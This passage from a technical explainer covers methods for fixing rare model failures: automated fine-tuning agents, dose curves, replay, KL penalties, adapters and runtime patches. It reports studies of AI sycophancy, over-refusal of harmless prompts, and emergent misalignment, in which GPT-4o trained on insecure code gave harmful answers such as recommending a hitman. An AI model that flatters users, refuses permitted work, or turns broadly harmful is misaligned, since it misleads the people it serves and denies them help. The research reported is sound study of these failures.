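All these experiments varied one or two quantities at a time. A real fix involves many more, because the team also chooses how to weight each kind of failing prompt, how many look-alikes to include and what learning rate to use. A3, the agent mentioned earlier that writes paired prompts, automates the search for all these settings. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (*A3*, 2026) developed it in an Anthropic research programme and released the code in March 2026.

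A3 starts from a single example of bad behaviour and drafts a hypothesis, a description of a category of prompts that should cause the same failure. It then produces new hypotheses by changing the topic or structure of existing ones, with at most two modifications at a time, and uses earlier results to guide each new batch. For each hypothesis, it uses Bloom to write 20 harmful prompts and makes a harmless version of each by replacing the harmful part. In the experiments, ten rounds produced about 50 to 60 hypotheses for each type of failure, or roughly 1,000 to 1,200 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones.

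The agent next divides this material into three parts:

- Training data, 70%.
- Validation data, 20%, which consist of new prompts from the same hypotheses as the training data. The agent uses them to compare settings.
- Out-of-distribution data, 10%, from hypotheses that are absent from training and differ clearly from those in it. These test whether the fix works on kinds of prompts that the model hasn't trained on.

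A second agent runs the fine-tuning. It trains a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) and mixes in general prompts with answers that the model itself gave before the fix. It chooses the share of general data, the weight of each hypothesis, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the size of the added weights. After each run it reads the results of all earlier runs and tries another combination, 30 times in total. Its targets are

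- a failure rate below 5% on harmful prompts;
- a loss of at most 1% on general benchmarks;
- the lowest possible false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts on which the model is needlessly defensive, among settings that meet the other two targets.

Setting firm limits on two of the measures and minimising the third avoids having to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer. It also stops the agent from accepting a large loss of ability for a tiny reduction in failures.

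Zhang and colleagues tested A3 on three failures, mainly in Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct, a small open model. The first was sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. Its harmless twins were conversations in which the user was right to object, so a model that just became stubborn would score badly. The second failure was taking sides on political questions. The third was "nesting jailbreaks", prompts that combine several simple tricks to obtain harmful content.

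On out-of-distribution prompts for sycophancy, the fine-tuned model failed in 5.3% of cases and had a false positive rate of 1.1%, so it narrowly missed the 5% limit there. Putting 20 well-chosen examples in the prompt, without changing any weights, left a failure rate of 35%. The fixes also carried over to tests written by other researchers:

| Fix | Test of the target behaviour | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
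|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 68.0% to 42.0% (lower is better) | 52.9% to 52.4% | 31.5% to 33.5% |
| Political neutrality | 45.7% to 70.4% (higher is better) | 52.9% to 52.4% | 31.5% to 31.2% |

Scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, stayed roughly level, but each has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether the model kept within the 1% limit. The remaining failure rate is much higher on the outside sycophancy test than on A3's own prompts. The two tests define the behaviour differently, but a team that relied on its own generated prompts would probably overestimate how well the repair worked.

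For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained on random mixtures with 15% general data, varying the harmful share of the remainder from 10% to 90%. A3 found better trade-offs between failures and false positives. However, it had 30 attempts and could change every setting, while there were five attempts with random mixtures, using settings hand-tuned in advance. Some of A3's advantage may come from having more attempts.

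Zhang and colleagues' test of a common shortcut is more informative. For the jailbreaks, they generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst answers, and trained on corrected versions. The resulting model still failed on 19% of validation prompts and 12.7% of out-of-distribution ones. They attribute the difference to A3's adaptive prompts and its reweighting of the data. When they used the same recipe to fine-tune the model on an existing public dataset against sycophancy, the failure rate went up.

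An amount of new data that works for one model can transfer poorly to another. When the team trained a second model, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, on the random mixtures with the settings tuned for Qwen, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%, which is close to guessing on questions with up to ten options. The two models are similar in size, and the failure being fixed was the same. To avoid this damage, A3 gave 85% of its training budget to general data and 15% to the fix. That protected the model's abilities, but the failure rate fell by only a little over 2% and the false positive rate by 6%. The run doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture, because the learning rate and other settings also differed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that for such a model it is better to include the corrective examples in the original general fine-tuning than to add them afterwards.

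In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a follow-up from the same programme, automated researchers propose the training method as well as the data. Across ten failures, their best methods reduced the targeted behaviour, including on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and largely preserved general ability. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the human researchers had only one attempt to propose a method, a serious handicap when the right amount of new data can only be found by trial.

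### Distinct examples and training weight

Two fixes can have the same dose, measured as a share of training, and contain very different amounts of information. Suppose that a dataset has 999,900 ordinary scenes and 100 fallen riders. A team can make the riders 10% of training by collecting 111,000 more of them. It can also show each of the existing ones 1,111 times, or multiply its loss by 1,111, which has much the same effect. In general,

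share of training = n × w / (n × w + m)

where n is the number of distinct new examples, w is the weight of each and m is the number of other examples. The base-rate shift depends on the product n × w. What the model can learn about the variety of fallen riders depends on n alone. With n = 100 and w = 1,111, it will probably memorise a hundred jackets and stretches of road.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) uses one number to set the proportion of candidate examples to keep and another to set how strongly the kept examples influence the final fine-tuning. This lets a team discard poor examples without weakening the fix, or reduce the fix's strength while keeping a varied set of examples.

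OpenAI recommends testing whether more examples are worth collecting by fine-tuning once on all the current data and once on half, then comparing the scores. It expects each doubling of the data to bring a similar improvement. If training on 500 examples fixes 80% of held-out failures and training on 1,000 fixes 84%, then 2,000 might fix 88%. Reaching 92% would then take 4,000 examples, and the gains must shrink at some point before 100%. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, but the advice applies to any model a team can train.

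A team can test whether more corrective examples would help with a rare failure by training once with all the current ones and once with half. If the ordinary data stays the same, halving the corrective examples also halves their share of training, so a lower score could result from less variety or from less weight. Doubling the weight of each remaining example keeps the share constant. If the two runs then score about the same, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help, and the team should look for different ones. Keeping all the examples and changing only their weight shows whether their current weight is too low or too high.

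### A procedure for choosing the dose

A team that can afford several training runs can measure the dose curve for its own model:

1. Before training, set aside failing cases, harmless look-alikes and a sample of ordinary use. Split each set in two, one part for choosing the dose and one for a final check.
2. Choose doses that grow by a constant factor, such as 0, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. The run with no new examples shows what retraining changes by itself.
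3. Keep all other settings fixed and train at least twice at each dose, to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. For each dose, plot the failures fixed against the regressions.
5. Discard any dose that breaks a limit agreed in advance, and choose among the rest.
6. Test the chosen model once on the data reserved for the final check.

Step 5 requires the rates to be converted into numbers of real events, since look-alikes are usually much more common than failures. Suppose that a million requests to a chatbot include 100 of the kind it gets wrong and 2,000 harmless look-alikes, and that the training runs give these results:

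| Dose | Failures fixed | Look-alikes newly refused | Failures removed per million requests | Regressions added per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 0.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 300 | 70% | 1% | 70 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 3% | 90 | 60 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 12% | 95 | 240 |

Adding more examples removes more failures but also causes more needless refusals, so the best number depends on how bad a failure is compared with a refusal. Going from 300 examples to 1,000 removes 20 more failures and adds 40 refusals, which is worthwhile if a failure is more than twice as bad as a refusal. Going from 1,000 to 3,000 removes five more failures and adds 180 refusals, which is worthwhile only if a failure is more than 36 times as bad. Instructions for building a weapon may well be that bad, but a tactless essay isn't.

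When the team also has to decide how many look-alikes to add, the number of possible runs multiplies. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reduces the number of runs by searching in two stages. The first stage varied only the number of safety examples and kept three promising values: 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400. The second combined each of these with five amounts of look-alikes, from 600 to 1,400, to counter over-refusal, for 15 combinations. On the validation set, 1,200 of each gave the best balance. This search can miss a good combination if adding look-alikes changes the best number of safety examples.

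The final check in step 6 matters more as the search gets longer, because the best score among many is partly luck. Suppose a team tries 30 settings, each with a true failure rate of 6%, and their scores on 200 validation prompts vary independently. The luckiest setting will typically fail on only about 3% of the prompts, so it will seem to meet a 5% limit that none of the settings meets. Scores from settings tested on the same prompts tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

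## Why does a fix damage other behaviour, and which training methods limit that?

Even a well-chosen amount of new training data can change behaviour that none of the new examples show, because a neural network uses the same weights in many situations. The weights that help a car's software recognise a fallen rider also help it recognise kerbs, shadows and rubbish bags, so a training step that adjusts them for the rider also affects how the software recognises those other things.

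### What one training step does to old behaviour

The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training lowers the loss by moving each weight a small distance in the opposite direction. Let g_fix be the gradient on the new examples, g_old the gradient on the old ones, and h the step size, or learning rate. A step on the fix changes the weights by −h × g_fix, which changes the old loss by about

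−h × (g_old · g_fix)

The dot is the inner product, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Both losses fall if the inner product is positive, but the fix makes the old behaviour worse if it is negative.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient is (1, 2) for the loss on old behaviour and (−2, 0.5) for the loss on the fix. The inner product of the gradients is 1 × (−2) + 2 × 0.5 = −1, so a gradient descent step on the fix with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the old loss by about 0.1. The same step lowers the loss on the fix by about 0.1 × (4 + 0.25) = 0.425.

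The same mechanism lets a fix improve behaviour on cases outside its training data. If the gradients for fallen motorcyclists and fallen cyclists have a positive inner product, training on fallen motorcyclists also helps with fallen cyclists. A method that stopped training on one case from affecting any other would protect the old behaviour perfectly, but the fix would work only on the scenes in its training data.

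As a compromise, gradient projection removes only the conflicting part of each step. In the example, it changes the fix gradient from (−2, 0.5) to (−1.8, 0.9), which has zero inner product with g_old = (1, 2). The step still lowers the fix loss by about 0.405. However, projection protects only the old examples used to compute g_old, and only when steps are small.

A well-trained model usually starts near a low point of the loss on the old data, where its average gradient is close to zero, so the first steps do little harm. The loss then rises roughly with the square of the distance the weights move, so moving them twice as far does about four times the damage. A high learning rate or a long training run can therefore do much more harm than a lower rate or a shorter run, even with the same data.

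### Forgetting and over-extension

Forgetting is the loss of a skill unrelated to the fix. In *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning*, Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model that translated 50 languages into English so that it would also translate Danish. Its translations from the other languages got worse.

In over-extension, the model applies the new behaviour to cases that only resemble the intended ones. Over-refusal is the best-known example. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) produced another by fine-tuning Gemma 2B, a small language model, on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The answer was always right, so the assistant always agreed. The model got better at arithmetic, but it also began to confirm wrong answers that it could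 have corrected. It did this most in mathematics, and less on capital cities and medical advice.

Forgetting an old rule and over-extending a new one can look alike in a test score. In another of Azarbal and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to name a colour from a point's position and a trigger word. They then reversed the answers for words about positive emotions only, and accuracy for every other category of word fell to zero. Azarbal and colleagues call this forgetting, but a model that had only lost the old rule would still be right occasionally by luck, so this one had probably applied the new rule to every word. The remedy for forgetting is practice on old tasks, while over-extension calls for counterexamples that show where the new rule stops.

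### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on almost any subject. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. For example, it recommended a hitman to a user who complained about their husband. With GPT-4.1, the newest model they tested, the rate of harmful answers was about 50%. They call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

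The team first reported the effect in 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*, and the version published in *Nature* in 2026 adds several experiments. In one, the team trained models on number sequences written by a model with instructions to be evil, after removing those instructions from the data. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the trained models also gave harmful answers, mostly when the questions had a format similar to the training data. Insecure-code models likewise gave more harmful answers when asked to reply in the form of Python code. A regression test that uses only ordinary questions can therefore underestimate the damage.

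One explanation is that the model learns something about the intent behind the answers. When the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the same code didn't make the model broadly misaligned. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned either, and neither did models trained to stop refusing harmful requests, although the latter did comply with such requests.

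Another explanation is that a general change is easier to learn than a narrow one. A model can fit the insecure code by becoming harmful everywhere, but to become harmful only in code it must also learn an exception. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a secondary account of the research, reports that the general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one and withstood disturbances better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find a solution that fitted the training data equally well without the broad harm, but found no clear example. They also measured how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity. The changes on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on unrelated test questions, as expected if both used the same weights.

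Stopping early doesn't appear to solve the problem. Betley and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten steps during training. After about 40 steps, models trained on insecure code began to answer the unrelated questions differently from models trained on secure code. The two groups already wrote different code by then, but the insecure-code model was still improving at its task, so stopping at that point would have given up some of that improvement. The effect also appeared in a version of the model that had never been trained as an assistant, so it doesn't depend on that training.

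A team repairing a failure seldom trains on harmful answers deliberately, but may do so by accident. Betley and colleagues cite studies that found the effect after training on bad advice about medicine, law, finance and car maintenance. If a cheap model writes the answers for a fix and gets most of them wrong, the damage may go well beyond the subject of the fix. But all the insecure-code data were bad, so these results don't show that a few wrong answers would have the same effect.

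### Replay

The simplest protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the training data for the fix. When the fix moves the shared weights too far, training on the old examples pulls them back.

Surprisingly little replay can be enough. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, trained five language models at Apple, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on general web text. They then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of specialised text, with general text making up between 0% and 5% of the mixture. Their measure of forgetting was the rise in loss on general text. Across 1,500 runs, the final loss closely followed the formula

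loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

Here D is the amount of specialised text, N is the number of weights and p is the share of replay. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text. Forgetting grows with D and shrinks with N. Because B is large, even a small share of replay greatly reduces forgetting.

Replay helps more when the new text is less like general web text. For mathematics problems, B is 9,135 and α is 0.74, so 1% replay divides the middle term by (1 + 91.35)^0.74, or about 28. For Wikipedia articles, which are closer to web text, B is 287 and α is 0.53, so 1% replay only halves the term, and 5% cuts it to about a quarter. Replay does not reduce the constant E, which is about 0.05. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to restarting training at a higher learning rate than the original training ended with.

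In one run, 1% replay amounted to only 600,000 tokens by the best stopping point. Replay barely affected how well the models learned the new text, but repeating a small set of old text many times made them overfit to it, so the replay data needs to be varied. The loss on general text is an average, so it could stay level even if the model lost one uncommon skill.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) seems to contradict the 1% result. It models a system as a mixture of old and new behaviour and finds that ordinary fine-tuning with a given share of old examples keeps exactly the same share of the old behaviour, so 1% replay would preserve 1%. The results probably differ because the theory makes the two behaviours compete for one total probability, whereas a language model can usually tell a maths problem from a news article by the prompt and so can keep both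 behaviours. The theory is a better guide when the prompts look alike but the answers differ, as with harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

### Choosing which examples to replay

Random replay spends much of its effort on examples that the model was never going to forget. Mix-CD, the method that Bai and colleagues propose, favours those that the original model got right and the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Finding them directly would require running the model on a large number of old examples, which costs about a third as much per example as training on it. Mix-CD avoids this cost in four steps:

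1. Divide the old data into groups, for instance by language, and replay a random selection.
2. For each group, count how many of the replayed examples the model has forgotten. Training already computes the model's output on these examples, so the count costs nothing extra.
3. Draw more of the next replay examples from the groups with higher rates of forgetting.
4. Update the counts and repeat.

Suppose the model has forgotten 10 of 200 replayed French sentences (5%) and 60 of 200 Korean ones (30%). Each Korean sentence is then six times as likely as each French one to be chosen in the next round.

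In tests on sentence comparison, question answering and translation, Mix-CD balanced old and new skills better than random replay did with the same amount of computation. At least twice as many of its replayed examples were ones the model had forgotten, compared with random replay. Methods that ran extra checks to select examples did no better than random replay, because the checks used computation that could have gone into training.

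Bai and colleagues used models that are small and old by current standards. Mix-CD needs a record of how the original model performed on the old data. Its groups may also be too coarse for rare behaviour. If the model forgets one unusual kind of sentence in a large group it otherwise remembers, the group's overall rate of forgetting hardly changes. Bai and colleagues say the effect on small groups needs further study.

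### Penalties on changed outputs

A team can also penalise the model for giving different outputs from the old one. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the old model gives each possible output i a probability pᵢ and the new model gives it qᵢ, then

KL(old ‖ new) = sum over i of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If the old model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, and the new one changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.25, or about 0.23. It is zero only if the probabilities stay the same. The team averages the divergence over a set of protected prompts, multiplies it by a chosen weight, and adds the result to the loss on the fix. This requires running the old model on those prompts too, or storing its outputs.

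Azarbal and colleagues compared this penalty with replay and other methods in a deliberately difficult test. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep the harmful behaviour from spreading beyond medicine. The harmful advice stood in for any behaviour that is appropriate only in one domain. They had only about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

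When those examples were mixed into the training data, the model learned to answer them well but still gave harmful answers to other questions. Giving them more weight eventually prevented the wider harm, but the model then learned less of the intended behaviour. The KL penalty gave a better compromise than the more complicated methods, including gradient projection, and longer training improved it further. Azarbal and colleagues mention an independent experiment on the same medical data that also favoured the penalty over mixing. Still, every method faced a trade-off between learning the new behaviour and preserving good behaviour elsewhere.

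A plausible reason the penalty works better is that it uses more information from each example. Replay trains the model to reproduce one recorded answer per example, and the model can memorise these answers when there are only 300 examples. The penalty compares the probabilities of all possible next words at every position.

Apple's 1% result and the failure of mixing here are compatible. Bethune and colleagues drew fresh text from the whole of the original training data and measured forgetting on more of the same. Azarbal and colleagues reused a few hundred examples and tested the model on questions those examples didn't cover. In their arithmetic experiment, only examples about common divisors stopped the model agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors. Examples in which the assistant rejected wrong claims about capital cities did little. The results varied a lot between runs, but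 they suggest that protective examples work mainly for similar questions. A team therefore needs to know which behaviour is at risk before it can choose protective examples.

### Low-rank adapters and weight averaging

A3 trains a small set of added weights called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The change to a layer's weights is the product of two narrow tables of numbers, and only these tables are trained. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full update has about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. This saves memory and restricts the directions in which the layer can change.

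Restricting the change to a few directions doesn't guarantee that old behaviour survives, because the change can still be large and one of those directions may matter for old behaviour. The restriction may also limit the fix. Bethune and colleagues trained all the weights because earlier work had found that adapters usually learn new data less well. Azarbal and colleagues tested two more elaborate versions. O-LoRA, which trains separate adapters for the task and for the protective examples and keeps their directions at right angles, was ineffective. Safe LoRA adjusts the adapter using the difference between a model's weights before and after its training as an assistant. It did badly against sycophancy, possibly because that difference captures refusals better than honesty towards the user.

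Weight averaging happens after training. Each weight becomes

(1 − α) × old weight + α × new weight

where α is between 0 and 1. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name WiSE-FT, which Bai and colleagues describe as a way to balance old and new tasks. A simple case shows why it can do better than an even trade. Suppose that the old loss rises with the square of the distance from the old weights, and the fix loss with the square of the distance from the new ones. Halfway between them, the model has only a quarter of the damage to its old behaviour and keeps three quarters of the improvement on the fix.

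Averaging needs no further training, so a team can test ten values of α in the time it takes to run ten evaluations. But the calculation assumes that both losses are smooth and bowl-shaped between the two sets of weights, which is more likely when the weights are close together. A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures. If the car brakes only when its output passes a threshold, three quarters of the improvement may leave the output just below that threshold in some scenes, and the car still won't brake.

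### Training on the model's own outputs

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on answers written by people or another model. On-policy training, which reinforcement learning usually involves, uses answers the model has just produced itself. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training causes less forgetting. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new skill and preserving performance on older tasks. With reinforcement learning, performance on older tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved, while ordinary fine-tuning reached the same skill only with substantial forgetting.

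Their explanation is that many different sets of answers can solve a task, and on-policy training finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model must label a picture of an even digit, and any even digit counts as correct. For a picture of a 4, it gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.1, and odd digits a total of 0.4. If training keeps only the model's correct answers, the probabilities of "4" and "8" become 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17. The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is then ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Training on a dataset that labels every even digit "8" would also make the model always right, but with a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3.

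Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small network that had learned to classify both digits and clothes. They fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whatever the training method, while the size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%. For language models, KL divergence explained 71%. When they trained the small network by ordinary fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. A fixed dataset can therefore limit forgetting as well as reinforcement learning does, if its answers are close enough to the original model's.

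On-policy training can reinforce only answers that the model already gives sometimes, which seriously limits its use for rare failures. If the right answer appears once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has less than a 0.2% chance of containing it. A model that fails every time in some situation first needs training on correct answers from another source. On-policy training also takes more compute, because the model has to generate new answers throughout.

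Later tests have weakened the case for training a model on its own text. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) point out that comparisons between reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning change several things at once. To change only who wrote the text, they used distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger model's word probabilities. Either the large model wrote the text, or the small model wrote it and the large one supplied the probabilities, much as the expert in DAgger corrects the learner's own driving.

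The learning rate had a large effect on forgetting, while who wrote the training text made little difference. The average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.00001, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 0.00005. With one of the two training objectives, using the lower rate didn't reduce accuracy on the new task, which stayed between 71% and 73%. On-policy text did help the small model with harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but that advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

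This doesn't refute Shenfeld and colleagues, who had also varied their settings. In the distillation tests, both models came from the same family and the large one supplied a full set of probabilities, so even text written by the large model may have been fairly close to what the small model would write. In a smaller experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found a difference that the size of the change couldn't explain. An ordinary fine-tuning run and an on-policy run moved the model's outputs by almost the same distance, but the ordinary run kept 83% of the old performance and the on-policy run kept 95%. Trying a lower learning rate takes much less work than changing the training method, so it makes sense to try that first.

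The damage also depends on where the corrections come from. In self-distillation, the model generates text and learns to match the probabilities that a better-informed version of itself assigns to that text. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) compares such a teacher with an ideal one that has the same success rate but preserves the relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong answers. Any change the actual teacher makes to these relative probabilities adds to the divergence from the original model. If divergence predicts forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, this added divergence means more forgetting with no gain in success rate.

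### Where should the penalty apply?

Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task, which is convenient because a team always has that data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that it is the wrong place for a penalty. They prove a limit on how much an old task can suffer:

loss of performance ≤ B × √(H × KL / 2)

B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token on the old task. With scores from 0 to 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0002, performance on the old task can fall by at most 0.1. Divergence on the new task does not limit this fall unless the two tasks are similar.

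Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. GRPO and GSPO in the table are common forms of reinforcement learning. The last column gives the model's average score on 11 outside benchmarks, which was 59.5% before the training.

| Training | Average just after learning each task | Average after all five tasks | Outside benchmarks |
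|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the new task | 58.7% | 52.2% | Not reported |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO, their own method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning, but still forgot a lot. The penalty on the new task helped somewhat here, but across three model sizes it consistently slowed learning and didn't consistently improve the final result. This is compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding, because a quantity can predict forgetting well across many runs without being a good thing to penalise.

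A penalty on old tasks normally requires old data. Elastic weight consolidation (2017) uses that data once, to estimate how sensitive the model's outputs are to each weight. It then adds a penalty for changing weight k that is proportional to Fₖ × (change in weight k)², where Fₖ is the estimated sensitivity. Changing a weight with F = 100 therefore adds a hundred times the penalty of changing one with F = 1 by the same amount.

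CPO (Continual Policy Optimization) does not calculate the sensitivities. It treats the weights that moved most while the model learned earlier tasks as the important ones, and penalises further changes to them. This works better than choosing the same number of weights at random, which gave a final average of only 56.2%. Making the penalty grow with the size of each change also works better than making it grow with the square. A squared penalty is only 0.0001 for a change of 0.01, so many small changes can add up, and the final average with it was 57.4%.

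These results help explain why the total change in the weights predicted forgetting so poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment. A small change to important weights can do more harm than a large change to unimportant ones. However, CPO protects nothing during a team's first fix, because it has no record of earlier movements until the second task. Its average on the outside benchmarks was good, but the score on RealworldQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% before training to 49.4% after it.

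## Can a failure be patched without retraining the model?

Unlike fine-tuning, a patch changes few or none of the model's weights. Most patches consist of a condition, which determines when the patch acts, and a correction, which it applies. When the condition is false, the system behaves as it did before.

Patches can also be quick to write and easy to undo. A3 used 30 training runs to tune a fix, whereas an engineer can write a simple rule in an hour from a single failure. If the rule causes trouble, the team can switch it off. Undoing a round of fine-tuning means going back to the old weights, which also discards anything useful the model learned in that round.

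### Rules, filters and operating limits

Some patches change only the model's input or output. To stop GPT-4.1-Mini from recommending blades as prison survival tools, a developer could add a filter that replaces any answer that describes a weapon. A filter that searches for the word "blade" would miss an answer recommending a sharpened toothbrush and would block advice on ice skates. A second language model could classify answers by their meaning, but it would add delay and make its own mistakes.

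In a self-driving car, a rule can override the driving model, for instance by capping the speed near a stopped school bus. The rule still needs something to detect the bus, so it can't help if the car fails to detect buses.

An operating limit keeps the system out of conditions in which it fails. Waymo, for example, has restricted its cars' use of freeways. If 80% of a car's failures to detect fallen riders happen on unlit roads, which make up 5% of its miles, barring the car from those roads would prevent most of the failures with little loss of service. But it would also stop the fleet from recording fallen riders there, and a permanent fix needs those examples. The team would then have to get them by staging falls on unlit roads or sending out cars with safety drivers.

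### Editing the program that runs an agent

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for instance by clicking through a web shop. The program around it, called a harness, assembles the text that the model reads, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-R1*, trained a second model, the "engineer", to patch this program. The engineer has 9 billion weights. It reads records of failed runs and writes short pieces of code that can act at four points:

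- before the task starts, to add general guidance;
- before each decision, to add a hint that suits the current situation;
- after the model chooses an action but before it takes effect, to block or replace the action;
- after the result comes back, to suggest a way forward if the agent is stuck.

The engineer first learned from 877 patches that GPT-5.5 had written and that had not lowered the agent's score. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward

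average over all tasks in the batch of (score with the patch − score without it)

The batch includes tasks that the agent had already solved, so a patch that breaks them earns less.

Shao and colleagues used three test environments: web shopping, household chores in a text-based world, and database queries. In one experiment, the engineer saw ten failures from each environment and wrote one patch for each. The team then applied the patches to the other 1,270 tasks, and repeated the experiment with three sets of failures. They gave two much larger general models the same job.

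| Model that wrote the patches | Usable patches | Change in success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness-R1 | 9 of 9 | +8.9 ± 1.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 of 9 | −0.4 ± 3.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 of 9 | −4.3 ± 2.5 points |

The loss for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too small to distinguish from no change. The gain also drew on more than ten failures, because the engineer had already trained on about 1,500 sets of failures from other tasks in the same environments. The larger models had no such training. The experiment therefore shows that a trained engineer can generalise from ten failures in a familiar environment, but not how well it would do in a new one. The engineer did help unfamiliar agents. When it wrote patches for 20 other models from their own failures, their success rose by 7.1 points on average.

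### Small added modules

Some patches add a small trained module inside the model. *FailPatch*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), does this for a robot model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Just before its last layer, the model has condensed its input into a list of numbers, h, and the last layer W turns h into the next 50 movements. The module contains eight small networks, each of which proposes a correction Δ to h, and a router that picks one of them or the "null" route:

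- with correction k, the movements are W × (h + Δₖ);
- with the null route, they are W × h, as in the original model.

A failed run shows where the robot went wrong but not what it should have done instead. Yu and colleagues therefore took the two kinds of information from different recordings:

1. They ran the original model until they had 50 successful and 50 failed runs per task. GPT-5.5 marked where each failure began. In 80% of the 200 simulated failures, its mark was within one block of 50 movements of a person's.
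2. They used 50 successful demonstrations per task to train the eight networks, so that the corrections lead to movements a robot can carry out.
3. They trained the router to choose the null route in clean successful runs, and in failed runs up to the point where the failure began.
4. For states after that point, they trained the module to move h towards the median of the 20 most similar states from successful runs.

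Even after a failure has begun, the router learns to apply a correction only if it brings h more than 0.1 closer to that median, after a small deduction for the correction's size. Otherwise, it learns to choose the null route, which applies no correction. For example, if h is 0.8 from the median, the router learns to use the best correction if it reduces the distance to 0.5, but not if it reduces it only to 0.75.

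Yu and colleagues tested the module on four simulated tasks, such as stacking bowls, with 100 trials each. They varied only the number of failed runs.

| Failed runs per task | Average success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.25% |
| 10 | 53.0% |
| 30 | 58.5% |
| 50 | 60.5% |

Without failed runs, the module did no better than the original model, which succeeded in 49.5% of trials. Thirty failed runs added 9.25 percentage points, or 37 successes in 400 trials. The last 20 runs added only eight successes, which could be chance. The best score may be slightly too high, because the team may have tuned the settings on the same trials. All eight settings they varied did best at their default values, as one would expect from such tuning. On real robots, success rose from 37 to 52 out of 90 trials.

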